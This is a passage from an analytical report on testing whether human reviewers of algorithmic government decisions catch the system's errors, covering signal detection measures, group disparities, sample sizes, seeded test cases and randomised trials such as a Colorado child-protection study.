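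| Higher (*c* = 0.5) | 62% | 9.4% | 499 | 869 | 11.7% |

A manager who wanted to prove that the review was genuine might tell these reviewers to override more often. The reviewers would then catch more of the system's errors, but the agency's decisions would get much worse overall. Overriding less would help slightly, but at this level of skill no threshold brings the error rate below about 7%.

Human review improves only if reviewers get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates two reasons they may fail: they may not have access to the relevant cues, or they may not notice the cues they have. If the file lacks the payslip that would reveal a mistake, training won't help. A redesigned screen might also change how willing reviewers are to override outputs without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. Benk and Miller (2026) use signal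 detection theory to tell these effects apart.

Law can also shift the threshold. *Automation bias in the AI Act* suggests that the act may give providers a reason to design systems that encourage people to overcorrect. If overcorrection became systematic, it could replace a bias towards the system's outputs with a bias against them.

A proper test must therefore include correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Wixted calls testing only one kind a "surprisingly common mistake", and *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be. In its experiment, five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations. But one model's rejections of good recommendations rose from 58% to 96% when they came with a longer account of how someone had supposedly verified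 them. That model would have scored nearly perfectly on a test with only bad recommendations. Two of the five models barely changed, and human reviewers may respond differently, but testing people only on wrong outputs would still not show how often they reject correct ones.

The test also needs enough correct outputs. Reviewers who spoil 3.5% of correct outputs, the break-even rate in the benefits example, have about a 41% chance of spoiling none of 25, so a perfect score on a test that short is weak evidence that reviewers do better than break-even.

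Agencies should publish the values of *h* and *f* and use *d′* to diagnose problems. The formula for *d′* assumes that reviewers' impressions of wrong and correct outputs follow bell curves of equal width, which is often untrue of real data. The formula for the error rate after review doesn't require this assumption.

### The same reviewers, split by group

The benefits example shows a small improvement overall. Suppose that 8,000 of the applicants belong to group A and 2,000 belong to group B, which might be people who speak another language at home. The totals stay the same, but the results for the two groups are very different.

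| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| System errors | 560 | 240 |
| Errors fixed | 280 | 40 |
| Errors created | 186 | 90 |
| Error rate before review | 7% | 12% |
| Error rate after review | 5.8% | 14.5% |
| Override rate | 5.8% | 6.5% |

Review helps group A but harms group B, which widens the gap between their error rates from 5 percentage points to almost 9. The agency could truthfully say that review lowers errors, but not that it lowers bias.

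The override rates do not show this. An auditor who compared 5.8% with 6.5% might conclude that reviewers treat the groups alike, or even that they take slightly more care with group B. Green's proposal to track overrides for racial disparities is a sensible start, but the agency also has to find out how many of each group's overrides were right.

Reviewers correct half of the system's errors in group A but only a sixth in group B. They wrongly change 2.5% of the correct outputs in group A and about 5% in group B. The signal detection measure *d′* is about 1.96 for group A and 0.67 for group B, so the main problem is that reviewers are much worse at recognising errors in group B's cases. Reviewers may be prejudiced, or they may have thinner files or documents they cannot read. Someone has to read the cases to find out, because a translator would help with unreadable documents but not with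 prejudice.

### How many cases a test needs

A fall from 8% to 7.56% is hard to tell from chance. Suppose the agency compares one set of cases that the system decides alone with another set that people review. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A slightly simplified version of the formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size calculations, gives the number of cases needed in each set:

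> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% threshold and the 80% chance of detection, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. Entering 0.08 and 0.0756 gives roughly 58,000 cases in each set, or 116,000 in total.

The agency can manage with far fewer if it scores each case twice, once for the system's output and once for the decision after review. The two scores come from the same case, so differences between easy and hard cases no longer blur the comparison. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* uses McNemar's test for paired judgments of this kind. That test depends on the share of cases in which the two scores differ, *D*. The approximate formula is:

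> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Review changes whether the decision is right in 596 of the 10,000 cases, so *D* is 0.0596 and the agency needs about 24,000 cases. To measure the net effect, experts need to find the right answer only for the cases that reviewers override, about 1,400 of these, because a case that reviewers leave alone has the same score before and after review. Calculating the detection rate takes more work, because experts must also look for errors among the outputs that reviewers accepted.

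These figures assume that the cases are independent. If ten people review all 24,000, one careless reviewer affects thousands of decisions, so the agency needs more reviewers as well as more cases.

Larger effects are much easier to detect. To tell an error rate of 8% from one of 6%, the agency needs about 2,550 cases in each set. To detect the harm to group B, it would need about 800 of that group's cases, if it scores each one before and after review. A moderate-sized test can therefore detect serious harm to a small group even when it cannot confirm a tiny overall benefit, if the agency deliberately samples enough cases from that group.

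An agency may reasonably decide that confirming a gain of 0.44 percentage points isn't worth the cost, but it should then stop claiming that review lowers errors. It could instead say that the effect is too small for its test to detect, and give the range of effects consistent with the results.

### When some errors matter more than others

A simple count of errors gives a wrongly refused benefit the same weight as a wrongly paid one. But a wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay its rent, while the agency may recover money it paid by mistake.

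Suppose that 250 of the 320 errors the reviewers fix are wrong payments and 70 are wrong refusals, and that 76 of the 276 errors they create are wrong payments and 200 are wrong refusals. Review then results in 174 fewer wrong payments and 130 more wrong refusals. That is 44 fewer errors in total, but review does more harm than good if a wrong refusal is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrong payment (174 divided by 130).

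The agency should therefore report the two kinds of error separately. Before it sees the results, it should also state how much weight it gives each kind, since it could otherwise choose weights that make the review look good. Publishing the tipping point, here 1.3, lets readers who weigh the errors differently draw their own conclusion.

How readily reviewers should override also depends on the harm each kind of error causes. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that, in signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on the benefit or harm of each outcome. If missing an error is much worse than creating one, reviewers should override more often, even though the total number of errors rises. A child protection agency might accept many needless visits to avoid missing one child in danger. That can justify a high false override rate, but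 only if the agency has said which error it is trying to avoid and can show that reviewers catch more errors of that kind.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

All of these calculations depend on someone knowing the right answer, but *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of research on decisions shared between people and machines, reports that there is often little agreement among human overseers about what it is.

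Some disagreement comes from the experts' own mistakes, and even a low error rate distorts the results. Suppose the experts' answers are wrong in a random 3% of the 10,000 benefits cases. Most of those mistakes fall on correct outputs, because correct outputs are far more common. Reviewers who rightly accept these outputs seem to have missed an error, so their measured detection rate is about 30% when the true rate is 40%. The measured net gain changes much less, from 44 errors to about 41. If the experts share the reviewers' prejudices, however, their mistakes are not random and the review will look better than it is.

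To limit these problems, the agency can have at least two experts decide each case separately, without knowing what the system or the reviewer decided. It can base its main results on the cases where the experts agree. For the rest, it can calculate the result twice, counting every disputed override first as a correction and then as a new error.

Suppose experts dispute 60 of the 596 overrides and agree that the other 536 consist of 290 corrections and 246 new errors. Review removes a net 104 errors if every disputed override counts as a correction, but adds 16 if every one counts as a new error. The agency then can't claim that review reduces errors, even though its experts agreed on 90% of the overrides.

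Some disputes will remain after discussion because the law leaves room for judgment, such as whether an applicant had a "good reason" for missing an appointment. In these cases, an error rate can't show whether a reviewer was right to depart from the system. The agency can still check whether the reviewer considered the factors that the law names, gave reasons that fit the file, and treated similar applicants alike. If most of its cases are like this, the agency should defend human review on the grounds that a person gives reasons for each decision and is responsible for it.

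## Designing the review and testing it before launch

Before a system affects anyone, an agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors. It defines the reviewer's job, assembles cases with known answers, and compares how well staff alone, the system alone and the two together handle them. It then tries remedies for the problems it finds and judges the final design against a pass mark set in advance.

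A checklist takes fewer resources than an experiment. An auditor confirms, for instance, that reviewers have had training and that the screen has a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that checklists may assume that oversight works without ensuring it. They suggest adding an experiment where a checklist gives unclear results, because experiments need specialist staff and their findings may not apply in other settings. Starting with a checklist is a good way to reject a bad arrangement, such as one where staff may not change the result. But a clear pass is weak grounds for approval, because an agency can meet every item on the list while its reviewers miss most errors.

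### Fixing the reviewer's job

Test results apply only to the job that was tested, so the agency has to write down the reviewer's job before testing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists conditions for effective oversight that include the power to change the result, access to the information needed to judge it, and self-control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that where managers measure how many cases each reviewer finishes, an override should not harm the reviewer's career.

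For a benefits office, the description might be that an officer sees the application, the pay records and the system's recommendation, has 15 minutes per file, looks for miscalculated income, and can change the result without asking a supervisor. Any of these details can affect how well review works. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance on a system, while having to answer to other people reduces it. If the agency later cuts the 15 minutes to five, the earlier test results no longer apply.

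### Building the test cases

For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions about food assistance in California. They based the topics on government records of real case errors, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions. Two experts confirmed each answer.

An agency can usually build a better test by running its own closed files through the system, because the wrong outputs will then be mistakes the system really makes. Invented mistakes may be easier to spot. The test should include enough files from each group whose treatment the agency worries about, and enough correct outputs to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them.

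The share of wrong outputs in the test is hard to set. Reviewers who find an error in half the files will soon expect errors and check more carefully than they would at work. But with a realistic share, each reviewer sees only a few errors, so the test needs more people or more time. If a system is wrong in 8% of cases and 30 officers each review 100 files, they will see 240 wrong outputs and 2,760 correct ones in total. That is enough to estimate a detection rate of 40% to within about six percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the officers differ a lot in skill. At 15 minutes per file, the test takes 750 hours of staff time.

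### Staff alone, the system alone, and both together

Gosciak and colleagues gave 45 of their questions to each of 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. A control group of 31 answered unaided. The other 94 saw a suggested answer to each question that appeared to come from a chatbot. The researchers had set these suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were right.

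| Accuracy of the suggestions alone | Caseworkers alone | Caseworkers with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 53–73% | 49% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 49% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 49% | 76% |

Suggestions of every quality helped caseworkers, but an agency that compared only the last two columns would miss how far they fell short of the best suggestions in the first column. Caseworkers who saw those suggestions scored 76%, when copying them would have scored at least 96%. Caseworkers also often failed to catch bad advice. On easy questions, about three-quarters chose the right answer unaided, but fewer than a third did after seeing a wrong suggestion. Their beliefs about the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

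These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. Officials who specialise in one programme might do better. An agency can still use the same method, choosing the suggestions in advance to test how its staff would cope with a better or worse system than the one on offer.

Other experiments also show that people working with AI do worse, on average, than whichever is better alone, the people or the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments and found a modest gap of 0.23 standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to find new experiments and update a pooled analysis of this kind, estimates the gap at 0.35.

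These averages compare the human-AI combination with the better of the person or the AI alone, so they do not show that adding AI makes people worse. They also cover many tasks unlike government work. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people. An agency that buys a system because it predicts better than its staff is in the second situation, so it has particular reason to test the system alone as well as with human review.

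The group working without the system matters just as much. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official sends them follow-up questions. The researchers built a system that suggests topics and drafts those questions, and tested it on past claims. The state's quality assurance team judged questions from the system alone, from officials using it, and from officials working unaided.

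Officials who used the system did no better than the unaided officials in the same trial, and were no faster, even though they liked it and its questions were much better than those in the historical files. Many agencies would have launched it on those two strengths alone. There was some sign that the system made different officials' work more alike, which could be useful in an office where the outcome depends on who gets the file.

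### Testing for bias: the Joint Research Centre experiment

None of these comparisons shows whether review protects people from discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in the experiment with hiring and lending professionals that the European Data Protection Supervisor described. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain the experiment's method in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

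The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a proxy for job performance. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay, as a proxy for creditworthiness. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models used neither.

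Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals from the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if they chose well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The advice came with a grade for each characteristic. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair model that it was designed to prevent this.

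The professionals followed both kinds of advice at the same low rate. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model's advice.

Yet the advice changed who got chosen. Professionals without a model favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality, and the generic model led professionals to discriminate against Italians. So the low rate of agreement did not protect applicants, because even occasional reliance on a biased model passed on some of its bias.

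Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, and conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much without a model as with one, even when the model was fair.

The experiment replaced a real job with five minutes of adding up numbers, and a real loan with a game played for a few euros. The participants worked in private firms and chose between two people, whereas a benefits officer applies legal criteria to one person at a time and may have to give reasons. The screen also listed gender and nationality as separate graded items, which may have made participants think about them more than an ordinary file would. The experiment is good evidence that having a person involved does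 not by itself stop discrimination, but it gives little indication of how much bias a particular office would show.

An agency can reuse the design with its own files by having similar groups of staff work with no system, the proposed system, or a version with the suspected bias removed. The 13 professionals the researchers interviewed put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and an agency should expect the same problem. If it expects reviewers to correct bias, it has to tell them so and tell them what to look for.

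### Why the particular system matters

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when face-recognition software wrongly matches photographs of two different people. The software scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score is above a threshold, which the buyer can set. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches.

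The researchers took pairs of faces from different people that four commercial algorithms would wrongly match. They sorted the pairs into three bands, from errors that occur only at a lax matching threshold to errors that occur even at a strict one, and picked the hardest pairs in each band. Then 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces each judged 12 pairs selected by one of the algorithms, nine of different people and three of the same person.

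Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the laxest band and 21% in the strictest, so their detection rate fell from about 92% to 79%. (The paper's discussion section says at one point that detection fell by more than half, but according to its figures, misses more than doubled.) The false matches that get past a strict threshold are between people who really do look alike. An upgrade can therefore make errors both rarer and harder for reviewers to spot.

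A strict threshold can still leave fewer false matches after review, even though reviewers accept a larger share of the ones they see. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of strangers. A threshold that lets through one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them leave about 85. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers who accept 21% leave about two. But if an agency tests its reviewers at the lax threshold and finds that they catch nine false matches in ten, it would be wrong to claim the same rate at the strict one, where they catch about eight in ten.

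Results also depended on which algorithm had chosen the pairs. The published figures imply that, in the strictest band, volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from the best of the four algorithms and 29% from the worst, although all four had similar accuracy on their own. An agency choosing between two equally accurate products should therefore test both with its reviewers.

The volunteers were much worse with true matches, and recognised only 67% of them. With a false override rate of 33% and a detection rate of 79%, review would reduce the total number of errors only if about 30% or more of the software's matches were false. Police might still accept that trade, because a wrongful arrest is worse than a missed lead. The false override rate may also be lower in real use, because the researchers chose the least similar true pairs, and showing three times as many strangers as true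 matches may have encouraged people to answer "different".

Other features of the study probably made the reviewers look better than they would in practice. The photographs were all of high quality, and the volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided. Officers often do know, and knowing that the algorithm declared a match could make them less likely to reject it.

### Who should take part

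Green would test lay people before practitioners, because experiments with lay people are quicker and can include more participants. His own experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen used lay participants. In 2019, Green and Chen gave participants a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithmic risk score, and asked them to decide. In Green's summary of the work, algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudge when to depart from it, and participants showed racial bias in how they used it. In later experiments, seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. These studies are a large part of Green's evidence against relying on human review.

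One objection to testing with lay people is that they lack officials' training and local knowledge, and won't be asked to explain their decisions in court. Such a test could reject a review process that experienced staff would make work, or approve one that staff would resist.

Results changed with the participants in experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose research Gaudeul and colleagues cite. They gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants.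 However, a recent national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits may have made those officials unusually alert, so the result does not show that civil servants are immune to selective adherence.

Green accepts that an agency could test only practitioners, and he expects tests with laypeople to matter less as researchers learn more. Testing laypeople first makes sense as a way to discard bad designs cheaply. But their results should count towards the pass mark only where the real reviewers will be equally untrained, as some staff who check face matches are.

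### Which remedies work

If reviewers do badly in the first test, the agency can change the screen, the training or the procedure and test again, though the evidence for the usual remedies is uneven.

**Judging before seeing the output.** The reviewer records a decision, then sees the system's answer and may change the decision. This is a type of cognitive forcing function, which *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes as prompting people to engage more reflectively with advice. An experiment it cites, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though participants liked them least. The first answers also show what each reviewer would have decided unaided. This kind of review takes longer because staff have to work through the whole file, so an agency that bought the system to avoid this work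 may lose most of the saving. It also doesn't help when a reviewer's first answer is wrong and they stick to it.

Policies on "meaningful" review often require explanations, but in the research Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. In one study this happened even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment had the grades for each characteristic as an explanation, but they followed the biased model as readily as the fair one. Showing the evidence may work better than explaining the model. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word, so that a caseworker can check it, and are studying whether this improves accuracy.

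Teaching reviewers about automation bias has a poor record, since the bias can persist afterwards. Training in the task itself looks more promising. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced people compared faces more accurately after learning to focus on particular features, though the benefit depends on the method. For a benefits officer, the equivalent would be practice reading payslips. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including cases in training where the system is known to be wrong, which is sensible but needs testing. If the practice files contain only errors, staff may just learn to override more.

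A general warning that the system makes mistakes doesn't help a reviewer identify which outputs are wrong. Gosciak and colleagues report limited evidence that warnings work, and a risk that they also reduce trust in correct answers. A confidence score can in principle help more because it differs from case to case. It has to be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of answers marked "90% sure" are right. Even then, it may not improve accuracy if people and the system tend to make the same mistakes.

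The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric matches separately. In the face-recognition figures for the strictest band, a single reviewer accepts 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones. If two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only about 4% of false matches, but they would also both confirm only 45% of true ones. The real reduction in accepted false matches would be smaller, because two strangers who look alike to one reviewer tend to look alike to the next. A second reviewer makes most sense where acting on a wrong output is far worse than failing to act on a right one.

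Reviewers could also learn from the results of their decisions. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never found out whether their own decisions or the system's had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test this proposal.

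### Setting the pass mark

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an agency could defend almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible. The agency should therefore publish its pass mark and method of analysis before the test begins. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly registered their hypotheses publicly in advance.

For the benefits office, the pass mark could have three parts. Review must reduce the system's errors by more than chance would explain. No group's error rate may rise by more than one percentage point. Wrong refusals, which do the most harm, must not increase at all. The numbers are a matter of judgment, and a council or regulator may want to set them. The people who want the system launched must not be able to change them after seeing the results.

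The more remedies an agency tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look effective by luck. If an agency tests five new screens, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. The agency should therefore use one set of cases and staff to choose a design, and a fresh set to decide whether that design passes.

A passing test result also goes out of date. Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often to repeat a test, and list system updates and personnel changes as possible reasons to do so. The face-recognition results suggest that any change to the threshold should also prompt a retest. An administrator can make that change in seconds, and nobody might think of the result as a new system.

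### What a laboratory test misses

A caseworker in an experiment answers questions for an hour or so, without the queue, phone calls and targets of the job. Almost 37% of participants in the chatbot experiment failed a demanding check of whether they were reading the instructions. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers' attention is also divided at work. That was a better choice than testing only attentive participants.

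The format of a test can also make the task too easy. The real chatbot that inspired this experiment got 85% of a set of questions right when it could choose from a list of answers, but 76% when it had to write its own. A laboratory experiment also cannot show whether staff will keep using a tool. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's report on the same project, also covers a 14-week pilot, during which use of the chatbot tended to decline.

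It is harder to test whether reviewers will catch rare errors. If a system is wrong once in 500 cases, a reviewer who handles ten a day will see an error about every ten weeks. A test lasting a few days cannot reproduce the effect of those weeks of correct outputs on a reviewer's attention.

Participants in a test might be less careful than usual because nobody loses their home if they get a case wrong, or more careful because they know someone is watching. Being watched may have made officials more careful in the Colorado trial, where the unaided officials did as well as those with the system and both did better than the historical files. Officials may write better questions in a trial than in their everyday work. If so, the trial understated how much the system could help a tired official with a full queue.

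A laboratory test can therefore overstate or understate how well review will work. It will mostly overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because it leaves out pressures they face on the job. If reviewers miss most errors when they are fresh, observed and have enough time, the agency has little reason to expect them to catch more at work. A good result justifies a cautious launch with further measurement.

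### Seeded cases

Airports can measure how well security officers detect threats during ordinary work. Officers who X-ray luggage almost never see a real bomb, so managers cannot measure detection by counting the bombs officers catch. Instead, software projects a false image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. An officer who notices it responds as if it were real, and the software then identifies it as a test. It also alerts officers who miss one. This gives the airport a detection rate and gives officers regular practice and immediate feedback.

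An agency can use seeded cases to test whether reviewers catch errors. It takes a closed file in which the system made a known error, changes the identifying details and places the file in a reviewer's queue. The computer blocks any resulting payment or letter, and the reviewer learns the right answer afterwards. The agency can start before launch, in a rehearsal where staff work through a normal queue without their decisions taking effect, and continue once the system is live.

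Suppose 30 reviewers handle 200 cases a month each, and 2% of those are seeded. That makes 120 seeded cases a month, which take about 30 hours to review at 15 minutes each. If all of them contain errors, a year's results give a precise detection rate for the office but only a rough one for each person. Each reviewer sees only 48 seeded errors in a year, so their measured rate could easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low. Disciplining someone on that basis would be unfair and would teach staff to hunt for the tests.

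Some seeded cases should contain correct outputs, or reviewers can improve their scores by overriding more often. The files also have to be convincing. A luggage officer sees one image, but a caseworker may look an applicant up in another database or telephone them, and could discover that the applicant is invented. Seeding works best where the reviewer decides from the file alone. Elsewhere, the agency may need experts to re-examine a sample of real decisions instead.

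Staff should know that seeded cases exist, but not which ones they are. Knowing this will probably make them more vigilant, which would distort a one-off measurement. If the agency seeds cases permanently, the extra vigilance becomes part of how the office normally works, and the measured rate remains valid for as long as the seeding continues.

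## Measuring human review in live cases

An agency can use seeded cases to measure whether reviewers catch planted errors. To find out whether review helps real defendants, claimants and children, it has to measure decisions that take effect, and for many of those nobody learns the right answer.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants before trial and detains 200. Of those released, 120 (15%) miss a court date or commit a new offence. The county wants to know whether releasing the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to fewer of these failures. That would have meant detaining 100 of the people the judge released and releasing 100 of those the judge detained. The records show that 30 people in the first group failed, so detaining that group would have prevented 30 failures. But nobody knows how the second group would have behaved, because they were in jail. If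 none of them had failed, the overall failure rate would have been 90 in 800, or 11%. If all of them had, it would have been 190 in 800, or 24%. The judge's 15% falls inside that range, so the county cannot tell from the records whether using the scores would have been better.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that this problem, known as selective labels, arises wherever officials screen people in or out. Collecting more records of the same kind does not solve it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of offenders who are ineligible for bail, none of whom are released to learn from. Statisticians can fill in the missing outcomes, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

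Even the outcomes that agencies record are often official decisions, such as arrests or the removal orders that the Allegheny tool predicts. If a high score leads staff to watch a family more closely, they may find more reasons to remove a child, and the score will then look accurate.

The law also usually prohibits letting the system decide a group of cases alone for comparison. Staff may apply what they learn from the system's outputs to cases where they don't have them, which makes the difference between the two kinds of case look smaller. A trial large enough to measure an average effect may include only a few dozen people from the minority group whose treatment most concerns the agency.

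Researchers avoid some of these problems by randomising who sees the output, comparing cases on either side of a score cutoff, comparing stricter officials with more lenient ones, or studying a fault in the system.

### Randomising who sees the output

The simplest design, used in prospective benchmarking, is to randomize whether the official sees the system's output in each case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can use this design to tell whether the output makes decisions more accurate, even though selective labels prevent them from measuring how accurate either group of decisions is.

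They define a mistake by what the defendant would do if released without paying bail. A judge can release someone who then gets into trouble, or demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved anyway. Only the first kind of mistake shows up in the records. Suppose a trial has 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, got into trouble | 150 | 130 |
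| Released without bail, behaved well | 600 | 590 |
| Had to pay cash bail | 250 | 280 |

Showing the score reduced mistaken releases by 20. Nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions in either column. But because the computer assigned cases at random, both groups should contain the same number of people who would behave well if released, apart from chance. Judges who saw the score released ten fewer of them, so they must have demanded unnecessary bail from ten more. The score therefore prevented ten mistakes overall. In general:

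> Change in mistakes = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) − *w*(*B*₁ − *B*₀)

Here *T* is the share of all defendants who were released and got into trouble, *B* is the share who were released and behaved well, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean the score was shown or hidden. The weight *w* is how bad an unnecessary bail decision is compared with a mistaken release. In the example, showing the score does more harm than good if *w* is above 2.

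The method assumes that the score can affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that one case does not influence the next. It also does not account for whether bail would have prevented the trouble, which mattered in Wisconsin.

Randomised access does not directly compare staff with the system alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only a range for the difference between them, as in the example of the judge and the 1,000 defendants. The range narrows when officials and the system agree more often, because agreement leaves fewer outcomes unknown.

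### The Colorado child-protection trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday, teams of about five social workers decided which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate, and chose about 30%. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. It used several hundred facts, mostly about the household's history with child protection, but not race or ethnicity.

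The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. When a household first appeared, the software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown to the team or hidden, and that assignment stayed the same for any later reports. A similar trial in another agency made new team assignments each day, so a family could move from the unaided group to the assisted one with its next report, which makes the groups harder to compare. Workers in Colorado did not have to look at the score, but their notes record it for at least 73% of the decisions in which they could.

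Grimon and Mills judged the results using statewide hospital records. These records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, so selective labels do not affect the main comparison. They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from an average of about 0.17 per child to 0.13. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about a tenth of the difference between children the county placed in foster care during the trial and those it did not.

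Teams with the tool chose different families to investigate than unaided teams did, but they did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than those whom unaided teams passed over, which suggests that teams with the tool were better at recognising who was safe. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6% when the team had worked unaided.

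The tool also changed how teams treated Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams that could not see the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. Teams that could see the scores investigated low-risk Black children much less often, at rates similar to those for other children. Grimon and Mills detected no resulting increase in harm.

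Several of these results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for injury admissions runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The index result only narrowly passes the usual threshold for significance, and Grimon and Mills had registered its six components in advance but not this way of combining them. All six components fell. The sample included only 170 Black children. When they were divided by score and by access to the tool, the smallest group had 23, so one child's case could change its rate by four percentage points. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by half or more, but none of those changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for them because of an error in using a statistics package.

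The findings also depended on which outcome was measured. If the county had relied on its own records, it would have seen no significant change in removals or repeat reports, and the trial was too small to detect even a 15% change in removals. Repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools rose by 7.6%, but either change could be due to chance. Repeat reports are a noisy measure of a child's safety because they depend partly on who is in contact with the family.

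The same teams handled both groups of cases, so they could have applied lessons from the tool to their unaided decisions, which would have made the tool look less useful than it was. If they did, the benefit should have shrunk over time. The benefit was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, though these estimates are rough, and disappeared in the last quarter, when little time remained to observe hospital visits.

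### Why the Colorado teams may have done well

The score did not account for the new allegation. Workers heard the allegation read aloud before they looked at the score, so they always had important information that was missing from it. For example, a child with no history and a clear report of sexual abuse would get a low score, but state law requires an investigation. Training before the trial included examples like this, so workers understood what the score left out.

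The teams' notes suggest that the tool changed what they paid attention to. With the score available, they more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new or longstanding. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where teams recorded uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think that a quick summary of a family's history left workers more time to consider what had changed.

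Working in a team may also have helped, because members had to agree unanimously and could challenge each other's reading of the score. But teams made every decision in the trial, so there were no individual screeners to compare them with, and comparisons of larger and smaller teams were inconclusive about harm. A county where a single screener decides might not get the same result.

### What the algorithm might have done alone

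To estimate how the tool would have performed without people, Grimon and Mills imagined that the county had investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children in the unaided group. When workers had made the same choice as this rule, the outcome was known. For children whom only the workers had investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that the children would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of values for how much a visit might have helped.

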